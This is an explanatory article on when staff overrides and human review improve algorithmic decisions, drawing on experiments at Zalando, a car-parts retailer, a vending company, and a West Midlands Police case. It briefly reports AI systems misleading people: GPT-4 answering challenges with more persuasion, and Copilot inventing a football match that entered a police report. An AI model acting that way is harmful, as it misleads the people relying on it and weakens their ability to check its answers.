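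The researchers attribute the pattern to training data in which words such as "augmentation" have positive associations and "commoditization" has negative ones. In a summary for NYU Stern with the same title, Levina compares the models to a new MBA graduate or junior consultant who repeats what is popular. The comparison is plausible, but Rogelberg doesn't mention any consultants who answered the same questions, so we don't know whether people would have given more varied advice.

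Uniform advice can still be right more often than tailored advice. Suppose distinctive products are the right strategy for 70 of 100 companies. A model that recommends them to everyone is right 70 times, while a consultant who studies each company but judges poorly might be right only 65 times. But the model is always wrong for the other 30 companies, and a board can't tell from the answer whether its company is one of them.

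A board could test this by changing a fact that ought to reverse the recommendation. For example, the board of a quarry that sells gravel to builders who buy from the cheapest supplier could ask for a strategy, then say instead that builders will pay more for an unusual colour of stone, and ask again. If the model recommends a distinctive product both times, its answer doesn't depend on what customers want.

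## Overriding algorithms at three retailers

The Nvidia experiment scored about 300 people against a single share price. Retailers can test human judgement more thoroughly, because they set thousands of prices and stock levels every week and soon find out what sells. At the fashion website Zalando, an American car-parts chain and a Chinese vending-machine company, researchers let some staff overrides take effect, blocked others and compared the results.

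Overrides raised profit in some cases and lowered it in others. The car-parts buyers hurt results when they overruled the algorithm's stocking decisions but improved them when they corrected its forecasts. At Zalando, the overrides that software rated best in advance were profitable, while many of those it rated worst lost money. The vending company's workers did better with a limit on how many products they could cut.

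As in the BCG experiment, random assignment makes these comparisons reliable. Staff often override the algorithm when a product is already selling badly, so a firm that compared overridden products with the rest might blame an override for the poor sales that had prompted it.

### How Zalando sets its prices

Zalando sells clothes and shoes to more than 50 million customers across Europe. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's pricing system and two experiments with it. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

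Zalando first sells a new product at full price. Later, an algorithm sets its discount each week, between 0% and 70%, separately for each country. A forecasting model predicts how many units would sell at each of 15 discounts, and a second program picks the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. The forecasts are uncertain because most products sell in small numbers and fashions change quickly, so Zalando limits how large a discount can be and how far a price can move in one week.

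Category managers then review the prices, which they can lower but not raise. Each is responsible for one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and follows its trends closely. A manager may realise well before the sales data show it that a style is going out of fashion and that Zalando will be left with too much of it. An average category has about 39,000 products, so managers change only the prices they think they can clearly improve. Pricing managers in each country approve the changes in batches of up to thousands of products, checking the overall level of discounts rather than individual prices.

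During the period studied, managers set about 7% of prices by overriding the algorithm. The products affected brought in 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit, as one would expect of heavily discounted goods. In interviews, managers also gave a less useful reason for overriding. They couldn't see how the algorithm had reached its price and didn't trust it.

### One discount for every country

The algorithm sets a separate price in each country, but a category manager gives a product the same discount everywhere. This saves a lot of work, but it can lead a manager with good information about one country to make a bad override. Suppose a coat costs Zalando €60 and normally sells for €100, and a manager notices that it is selling badly in country A.

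| Invented example | Price of €100 | Price of €80 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 sold, €400 profit | 30 sold, €600 profit |
| Country B | 50 sold, €2,000 profit | 60 sold, €1,200 profit |
| Both | €2,400 profit | €1,800 profit |

The manager is right about country A, where the discount adds €200. But the discount also applies in country B, where it loses €800. Discounting the coat only in country A would have raised the total to €2,600.

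Zalando's data show that overrides make prices more uniform across countries. When the researchers blocked them, discounts on the same product varied more. The experiments didn't test whether managers would do better if they could set a discount for one country at a time.

### Blocking overrides at Zalando

The researchers began with a pilot on the overrides that seemed least likely to help. For every proposed override, Zalando's software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and the researchers ranked the overrides by the difference. They took the lowest-ranked half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of those overrides for 15 days. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change their behaviour.

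The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override, whatever its rating, in the randomly chosen group.

In both experiments they compared the change in each group from before the test to during it:

effect of blocking = (B₂ − B₁) − (A₂ − A₁),

where B is the average profit of the products whose overrides they blocked, A is the average for products whose overrides took effect, and 1 and 2 stand for before and during the experiment. The subtraction matters because the groups can differ by chance. In the larger experiment, the products with blocked overrides had already been 22% less profitable in the two weeks beforehand. Comparing profits only during the experiment would suggest that blocking cost 30% of profit, while the formula gives 13%.

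| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (worst-rated half) | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment, all overrides | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13% (uncertain) |
| Larger experiment, worst-rated half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11% (uncertain) |
| Larger experiment, best-rated half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The table covers only products that managers wanted to discount. Across the whole range, where about 93% of prices had no override, blocking had no clear effect on revenue or profit.

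Profit can rise while revenue falls steeply because a deep discount uses up most of the margin. If a retailer pays €40 for each jacket, selling 100 at €44 brings in €4,400 in revenue and €400 in profit. Selling 35 at €60 brings in €2,100 in revenue and €700 in profit.

The 237% gain is less dramatic than it looks. With the overrides in force, this group's profits and losses nearly cancelled out, so a moderate gain was a large percentage of the total. Judging by the effect on prices, the managers were also proposing much deeper discounts during the pilot. This may be why blocking the worst-rated half raised profit so much more in the pilot than in the larger experiment, where the gain could be due to chance.

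The 32% loss in the best-rated half is statistically significant, so those overrides were worth having. For all overrides together, the true effect of blocking could plausibly be anywhere from a 29% loss to a 4% gain. The overridden products earned about 7% of Zalando's profit, so a 13% loss on them would be about 1% of total profit.

Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. When sales fall by 39%, more stock is left in the warehouse, and Zalando may have to sell it more cheaply at the end of the season. The results don't include that later cost, so they may understate the value of the managers' discounts.

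### Why the algorithm could recognise good overrides

Zalando's software compared managers' prices with the algorithm's and had some success at predicting which overrides would do well. This is surprising because the algorithm should already have chosen any price that was forecast to earn more. Huelden and colleagues think the limits on discounts and weekly price changes explain it. A deep discount may have the best forecast but exceed the algorithm's limit, which a manager can go past.

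If they are right, some of the profit from good overrides came from the managers' freedom to break a rule, not from their knowledge of fashion. Zalando could then have earned part of that profit by relaxing the algorithm's limits. But the limits exist because the forecasts are unreliable, and a manager who independently wants the same discount as the algorithm provides some evidence that the forecast is right. To find out how much the manager's opinion adds, Zalando could let the algorithm exceed its limits on randomly selected products for which no manager has proposed a change.

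Huelden and colleagues recommend using the predicted margins to block poor overrides and let good ones through, which should work better on average than accepting or rejecting them all. However, the prediction relies on the same kind of data as the algorithm's price. Suppose a manager learns that shops are about to fill up with cheap copies of a boot, and wants to discount it immediately. If the forecast still shows strong demand at full price, the software will rate the override as poor and block it, even though the manager has private information.

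### Overruling stocking decisions on car parts

Car-parts shops have to choose their stock from an enormous range of parts. Customers need their cars, so they rarely wait for an order, and the average part sits on the shelf for about a year before it sells. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether an American retailer's buyers improved on an algorithm's choices.

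The algorithm identified products selling poorly in particular shops and recommended removing them to free space. It used local car registrations, the weather and each product's history, among other data. The buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the experiment applied the buyers' decisions in some shops but not in a random selection of others. It ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

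Shops that followed the buyers' decisions made 5.77% less profit. But the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23% on products in their growth stage, meaning ones new to the market. Most car parts are mature or in decline, so this gain was too small to make up for the losses on the rest.

The buyers' advantage on new parts probably came from their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, which gets the parts from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts of a new model are failing before the retailer has sold many of them. In interviews, buyers said they often exchanged this sort of information with suppliers. A supplier's impressions add little for a ten-year-old part, because the retailer already has years of sales records for it.

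Letting buyers override the algorithm only on growth-stage products would have kept the benefit without the losses, though the benefit might have been small. If those products earned 5% of the retailer's profit, a 23% increase in their profit would raise total profit by just over 1%.

### Correcting the forecast

In a later experiment at what seems to be the same retailer, buyers changed the demand forecast that the stocking algorithm used to decide what each shop should carry. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that these adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving the forecasts alone. The experiment involved 24 buyers and 17,476 products.

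The buyers didn't save their adjustments for special cases. Among established products, they changed the forecast for about four in five. This could easily have made the forecasts worse, because every change adds an error of its own unless it corrects one. If ε is the error in the algorithm's forecast and η is the buyer's change, then the variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

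The changes reduce the variance only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than half of var(η). Buyers therefore have to lower forecasts that are too high and raise ones that are too low often enough to make up for their unnecessary changes. They did so in this experiment, where var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, well past the threshold of about −1,180. A buyer who knew something useful about a few products but changed hundreds of others at random could still fail to reduce the variance.

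Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from new parts. The adjustments cut the average squared error by 61% for the 521 growth-stage products, but by less than 1% for established products.

The adjustments affected profit differently from accuracy. They significantly raised profit on the established products that had earned the most the year before, and made no clear difference to the rest. They also raised profit more on products from large suppliers, although they didn't significantly improve the accuracy of those forecasts. One possible reason is that squared error counts forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount as equally wrong. If a part has a margin of $50 and costs $5 to keep for a year, stocking two too many costs $10, while stocking two too few loses $100. An adjustment that leaves the retailer with two too many instead of two too few raises profit without making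 the forecast more accurate.

Kesavan and colleagues attribute these patterns to buyers' motivation, opportunity and ability. Buyers have more reason to take care over products that earn a lot, more room to improve on the algorithm when a product has little history, and presumably better information when the supplier is large.

The gains also came mostly from a small share of products. The tenth of products that had earned the most the year before produced about two-thirds of the total benefit, and the top fifth produced 97%. In three of the lower tenths, the adjustments reduced profit. If buyers had adjusted only the six tenths where they did best, the total gain would have been about 10% larger, and they would have reviewed 40% fewer products.

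### Whether the two car-parts experiments are comparable

There is a good argument for having buyers change an algorithm's inputs and leave its outputs alone. Suppose the algorithm stocks a sensor only in shops where it forecasts at least two sales a year, and it recommends removing the sensor from 200 shops. A supplier tells the buyer that demand will be twice the forecast. If the buyer can only accept or reject the removals, he may keep the sensor in all 200 shops. If he doubles the forecast instead, the algorithm might keep the sensor in the 60 shops that now reach two sales a year and remove it from the other 140. The buyer's information is about demand, and the algorithm is better at calculating what that demand means for each shop.

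However, the experiments differ in other ways too.

| | Stocking experiment | Forecast experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers could change | Whether a poorly selling product stayed in a shop | The expected demand for a product |
| Final stocking decision | Buyers | Algorithm |
| Random assignment | By shop | By product |
| Number of products | More than 30,000 | 17,476 |
| Effect of buyers' changes on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |

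In the stocking experiment, the algorithm had picked out products that were selling badly, and every override by the buyers kept a product on the shelves, so any reluctance to drop products would have pushed every mistake in the same direction. In the forecast experiment, buyers worked on a wider set of products and could change a forecast either way. The algorithm may also have improved between the experiments, and the buyers may have learned from the first one. The difference between a 5.77% loss and a 4.92% gain therefore does not measure how much it helps to override inputs instead of outputs.

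To measure that, the retailer would have to assign similar products at random to three groups. Buyers would change the forecasts for one group, the stocking decisions for another and nothing for the third.

Other research gives some support to changing inputs. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises Flicker's method, which takes managers' forecasts, corrects them for known biases and calculates orders from them. In eight experiments, the resulting orders did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones. Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, also found that workers at a drinks vending business were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice, but became more willing once it took their own forecasts into account.

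George Mason University describes a further way to divide the work: buyers could use what they hear from suppliers to decide which products the company should sell, and the algorithm could decide which shops should stock them. Buyers would then have far fewer decisions to make and more time to talk to suppliers.

### Two cuts per vending machine

A Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines uses AI to decide how to restock them. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether its workers should be able to change those decisions. They randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. One group couldn't override the system, another could override it freely, and the third could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine each time.

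| Compared with no overrides | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

Holding less stock saves money, but the lost sales usually cost more. Suppose the company holds $10 million of stock, which costs 20% of its value a year to hold, and sells $100 million of goods a year at a 30% margin. Unrestricted overrides would save $39,000 in holding costs but lose $357,000 in margin. With the limit, the company would save about $26,000 and lose no margin.

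Zhao and colleagues conclude that workers with a limit chose better products to override. These workers reduced inventory by about two-thirds as much as those without a limit. If the limit had only reduced the number of changes, good and bad alike, sales should have fallen by about 0.8%, two-thirds of the 1.19% drop without a limit, but they found no harm to sales.

Suppose a worker wants to stock less of five products in a vending machine beside a gym. She knows that two of them, both sugary drinks, have not sold since a nearby office closed. The other three have just had a slow week. If she can change all five, the machine will probably run out of some of those three. If she can change only two, she has to consider which reductions she is surest of, and will probably pick the sugary drinks.

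This works only if workers have some sense of which of their overrides are good. The experiment suggests that they do, at least when they have to choose. The gains were largest for experienced workers, products with high incentives and products in their growth stage.

Research on supermarkets suggests one reason why workers reduce stock too much. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* finds that staff tend to order less than the system proposes after a product has run out, when they might be expected to order more. The paper attributes this to censorship bias. If a shop stocks ten salads and sells them all by noon, it records ten sales even if 16 people wanted one. Someone who takes ten as the true demand will see no need for the larger order the system recommends. Nobody has shown that the vending workers made this mistake, but it would produce the same combination of lower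 stock and lower sales.

A limit of two reductions is also too low when something affects the whole machine. If the gym closes for a month, for example, the worker should reduce everything. The company could avoid this problem by letting workers report closures separately, as the sandwich chain could do with its branches. The limit applied only to reductions, so the experiment provides no evidence about limiting increases.

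Zhao and colleagues also simulated a policy that tailored override rights further, and estimated that it would raise the probability of a sale by 9.1%. The company hasn't tried the policy on its machines.

### When staff knew something useful

Human judgement adds value most clearly for new products. Growth-stage products stood out in both car-parts experiments and among the vending machines. A predictive model has few sales of a new product to learn from, but people can also learn about it from the supplier, early buyers or similar launches.

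A product with few sales may still have a long history, such as a part that has sold once a year for ten years. Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers* describes research in which algorithms made the final stocking decisions and did best on slow-moving products. When data is scarce, people have an advantage only if they have another source of information, and they may have none about a fuse for a 20-year-old van.

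The evidence on recent changes is weaker. Zalando's managers follow trends that take time to appear in sales figures, but the experiments didn't separate overrides based on trends from other overrides. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* describes managers who ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than a system recommended. In interviews, they said they expected demand to rise. The paper describes this discretion as complementing the system, which improved product availability without needing more stock.

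People may know where they have an advantage over a model but not act on it enough. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports a study of one product category at a car-parts retailer, based on company records without random assignment. Managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions, and in 38% of all decisions they probably shouldn't have, so only about one override in five was right. Their judgement was better on new products, but the odds of an override were only 10% higher for a new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers override 48% of decisions on five-year-old parts, 10% higher odds means they override about 50% of decisions on new ones.

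This pattern fits the idea that people give an algorithm's advice roughly the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't. It also helps explain why the vending company's limit worked, since a worker allowed only two changes can't spread them evenly over everything.

Pressure from other people can make overrides worse even when staff are well informed. Some of the shops in the FM magazine study belonged to independent owners, who worried about tying up cash and suspected the model was a way to sell them more parts. When managers overrode the model, they reduced stock 7% of the time for company-owned shops and 37% of the time for independent shops, where they often removed products that would probably have sold. Zillow's purchase target similarly pushed its offers in the direction managers wanted.

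### Repeated decisions and single ones

These systems all predict demand for products and make the same kind of decision thousands of times. Mistakes about individual products partly cancel out, staff see the results within weeks or months, and researchers can measure an average effect of a few per cent. The best-rated overrides at Zalando were profitable as a group, although some must have lost money.

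A single strategic decision, such as whether to buy a competitor, has none of these features. The directors may well know something that isn't in the data, as the buyers did about new parts, but the size of the buyers' advantage is little guide to the size of theirs. They also can't use the same methods to separate good objections from bad ones. A limit of two overrides per machine makes workers compare their ideas and keep the best, but a board with one objection to one acquisition has nothing to compare it with. Zalando's filter needs a forecast of how each override will turn out, and how the acquisition will turn out is what the directors are arguing about.

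## Designing human review, and where it fails

The retailers could test their staff's overrides because they make the same kind of decision thousands of times. A company that can't run such an experiment has to base its review on evidence from elsewhere. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

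### When working together helped

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. Apart from a correction for small samples,

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ is the average performance of people working with AI, M₂ is the average for the comparison group and s is the standard deviation of performance. Against people alone, the combination scored 0.64. If performance follows a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74% of people working alone. Against the better of the two, it scored −0.23.

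| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (uncertain) |

How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one set of experiments, an AI system was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and people using the AI were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human reviewers are least useful where the AI is strongest, which is also where companies most want to use it.

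The averages combine very different results and mostly describe one arrangement. In over 95% of cases a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. The comparison is also slightly harsh, because the better of the two is picked after the results are in and may owe part of its lead to luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022–23, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

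Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which had made no clear difference in the earlier analysis. That is only an association, and the agents may have misread some papers, since the team checked just 30 at each stage. Almost all the studies were new, yet the overall pattern was the same.

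People may also need practice with a system before they can tell when it is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on whether participants' answers were right.

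Studies with feedback averaged 0.12 against the better of the two, and those without averaged −0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Feedback is also easier to provide for some decisions than others. A vending-machine worker can see within days whether a product sold out, while a director may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was a mistake.

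### One weight for every forecast

People may fail to beat the better of the two partly because of how they combine numbers. Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using much the same weight every time:

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast.

Suppose a manager always submits the average of her own sales forecast and the algorithm's. One week the algorithm forecasts that her shop will sell 100 sandwiches. She knows about a promotion and correctly expects 140, but she submits 120 and the shop runs out. The next week she has no extra information and guesses 120. The algorithm forecasts 100 again, this time correctly, but she submits 110. She should have given the algorithm less weight in the week she knew about the promotion, and more the following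 week.

She needs a weight of 1 when she knows something relevant and 0 when she doesn't, so a better fixed weight wouldn't solve this. If promotion weeks and ordinary weeks are equally common, the weight with the lowest average squared error is 0.8, which leaves her forecast 8 too low in promotion weeks and 16 too high in ordinary ones. If promotions happen one week in 20, the best weight drops to about 0.17, and she would submit only 107 in a promotion week.

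In an online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm's forecasts the same weight each time, which raised their error by 20% to 61%. In another experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people which inputs the algorithm used, and error fell by 25% even though its workings stayed hidden. This is a cheap improvement for a company to try. For instance, the child-welfare call screeners described earlier were unsure what information their model had, and they could have learned this from a list of inputs.

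### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also give an AI system's answer too much weight by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt this year. She then reads a notice of late payments, which is four times as likely to appear if the supplier is heading for bankruptcy. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or a 31% chance. Her AI assistant has read the same notice and also reports 31%. If she treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again to get 16:9, or 64%, and might drop a supplier that will probably survive.

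Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information and didn't allow for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign cases to either a person or the AI, but rarely to both.

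*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when double counting makes AI advice harmful. This depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. With little overlap, the advice helps even people who double count. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, while advice from a strong enough one improves them. With high overlap, advice is never the best arrangement, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

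In all three cases, the AI eventually does best alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Nobody has measured the overlap for a purchasing department, so these results offer only general guidance. They suggest that an assistant gives a more useful second opinion when it reads files the buyer hasn't seen than when it rereads hers. The buyer can also write down which documents support each view and count any shared document once.

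### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

To guard against automation bias, a reviewer can study the evidence and write down an answer with reasons before seeing what the AI recommends. If the reviewer then changes the answer, they explain why. The company can later check how often reviewers abandoned correct answers and how often they corrected wrong ones.

A reviewer who records a view may still abandon it when it is right. The executives in the Nvidia experiment all recorded forecasts first, and those who then consulted ChatGPT still became less accurate. Because none skipped this step, the experiment doesn't show whether recording a forecast improves final decisions. Amin and colleagues mention related research on "cognitive forcing", which aims to make people think harder about AI advice. Interest in this approach grew after explanations of AI advice appeared not to reduce overreliance,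 and may have increased it in some studies.

The step could also encourage averaging, because a manager who has just written down 120 has a number to average with the algorithm's 100.

Some experts don't defer much to algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Seeing the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed a lot.

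The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university had presented the score as a rough guide. They may have used it sensibly or mostly ignored it. Admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the officers' independence led to better choices.

### Asking only for the adjustment

If people average too readily, a company can stop asking them for a full forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, suggest asking instead how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use. Someone with no such information should answer zero.

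Suppose ordinary sales are 100 and a promotion will add 40. If the company asks the manager for a total, she has to estimate both numbers. After a slow week, she estimates ordinary sales at 85 and answers 125. If the company asks only about the promotion, she answers 40, and the company adds that to the algorithm's estimate of 100 to get 140. The algorithm is better at estimating ordinary sales, so asking her to estimate them too only adds error.

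In experiments with students and online workers, the narrower question generally led to more accurate predictions, in line with the theory. Its advantage was larger when people were inconsistent in using information the algorithm already had, and smaller when they were inconsistent in using their private information, since that error would affect the answers to either question. For perfectly consistent forecasters, the theory predicts no difference.

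Balakrishnan and colleagues tested a similar instruction, telling people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, and reported a 34% reduction in error. Neither team's abstract describes a test in a working business, where someone could enter an increase they hope for as if it were information. The car-parts buyers improved profit by adjusting forecasts, but they adjusted so many that they were probably not relying only on private information.

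A company could require a reason with each adjustment, such as "office closed on Friday", and compare the adjustment with what happened. If the same reason keeps appearing, the company can add it to the model as an input.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A company can also let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. This is meant to stop people from changing answers that were already right, and it saves their time for cases where they are more likely to help.

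Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a rule for deciding where to draw the line. Suppose an AI system estimates a probability x that a statement is true, and its estimates are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% really are true. If it decides alone, it is right with probability

max(x, 1 − x).

V(x) is the probability that a person who sees the AI's estimate, x, gets the answer right. The AI should decide when max(x, 1 − x) is larger than V(x). For example, if people are right 88% of the time when they see an estimate of 95%, the AI should decide those cases because it would be right 95% of the time. If people are right 72% of the time when they see an estimate of 60%, people should decide.

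The team measured V(x) in an online fact-checking experiment, used it to predict how five arrangements would perform, and then tested them. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Giving people the uncertain cases along with the AI's estimate did better than full automation. Hiding the estimate made no clear difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

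The participants reacted too weakly to the AI's estimates, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement rather than because they distrusted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on how informative their own judgements were.

The fact-checking AI was GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement still sent a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, but it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They could calculate this without recruiting new participants because V(x) describes how people respond to an estimate, whichever system produced it.

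An AI's confidence is a poor guide to which cases need human review when the AI lacks a crucial fact. Meehl's formula would give the same probability that the professor will go to the cinema after he broke his leg, so a system that referred only uncertain cases to people would never send that one to somebody who knew about the accident. A company therefore also has to let staff raise cases themselves. Lee and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how well people choose these cases. Workers on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But in a study by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

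### Looking for contrary evidence

Human review doesn't help if the reviewer has already decided and looks only for support. Before a decision, the reviewer can write down what would show the favoured option to be wrong, then look for it. A buyer who has asked why a supplier relationship worked so well, for example, could also ask what went wrong and contact a former customer of the supplier. Asking the model to defend its first answer doesn't replace this search, since GPT-4 tended to respond to such challenges with more persuasion.

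This procedure targets slanted questions and sources, but none of the review experiments described above tested its effect on business decisions. The closest results concern prompts. Asking a model to consider a reversed trend or list pros and cons often left much of its bias in place. A person who looks for evidence outside the model might do better, but only if they have time to search and the authority to delay the decision.

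### Sampling what the AI rejected

A reviewer who sees only the items an AI filter selects can't notice a weak signal the filter discarded. To check for such misses, the company can have someone read a random sample of rejected items without knowing how the filter scored them.

A small sample can easily miss infrequent failures. If a sample of n items contains no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. If the firm with 9,600 unflagged reports reads 500 of them and finds no missed warnings, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 58 missed warnings across all 9,600 reports.

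The firm could get more from its reading by sampling more items from just below the filter's cut-off, though this wouldn't uncover a warning the filter had ranked near the bottom. It could also run early reports from past crises through the filter and count how many it flags, which would measure recall for familiar kinds of warning but not for new ones. Sampling can measure how much a filter misses, but there is no direct test of whether companies that sample make better decisions.

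### Testing whether reviewers know anything extra

Human review may be wasted effort if the reviewers know nothing that the model doesn't. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* proposes a test based on cases that look the same to the algorithm. If a person can predict how the outcomes of those cases will differ, they must be using some other information.

For example, a sandwich chain could pair shops with identical model inputs, and therefore identical forecasts, and ask each manager to predict Friday's sales. If the managers have no useful information beyond those inputs, the shop with the higher prediction will have higher sales in about half the pairs. If this happens in at least 15 of 20 pairs, the managers probably have such information, because chance would produce that result only about 2% of the time.

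The chain should compare sales with the managers' predictions, not their orders. A shop that orders more can sell more before it runs out, so the order itself could cause sales to match it. Passing the test also doesn't show that the managers' overrides help. Suppose a manager correctly expects sales to be lower than at the paired shop but predicts 50 when the true figure is 390. The manager knows something useful but would still make the forecast worse by changing it.

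*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the test to student advisers at Georgia State University. An algorithm flagged students at risk, and five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with students in the programme. After each meeting, the advisers recorded which of 20 listed actions they had taken, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting careers advice. The researchers then checked whether these actions were related to students' later results after accounting for the information an algorithm could have used.

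Five of the 20 types of action passed at the usual 5% threshold, when about one might pass by chance. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly relied on extra knowledge. The advisers' notes support the finding, because they often mention money problems, career goals or personal circumstances that wouldn't be in the university's data.

Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient. If students who received careers advice did better, the advisers might have known whom to advise, or the advice might have helped anyone. Records alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A company that wants a firmer answer has to randomly block some interventions and let the others take effect, as the retailers did.

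### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

Review can fail even when several experienced people take part. For example, West Midlands Police, the British force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, had to assess the risks of a football match on 6 November 2025 between Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, and Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel. It recommended that no Maccabi supporters receive tickets. Its written case included a match that had never taken place, an error that came from an AI search.

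The force is a public body that had to consider protests, community relations and a recent terrorist attack in Manchester. Few business decisions involve similar concerns, but the case provides an unusually detailed record of how review failed. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the meetings. Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, described his findings as preliminary.

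At first the force wanted to accommodate the visiting supporters. It changed its position after reading Dutch reports and holding an online meeting on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

On 16 October, a safety advisory group chaired by the city council confirmed its advice that Maccabi supporters should get no tickets. After public criticism, the chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing. The force delivered a report for a meeting on 24 October, and Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in it, four of which are in the table.

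| The force's written report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
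| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Someone at the force told inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told inspectors and MPs that the force hadn't used AI. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he later corrected this in a letter to the committee's chair.

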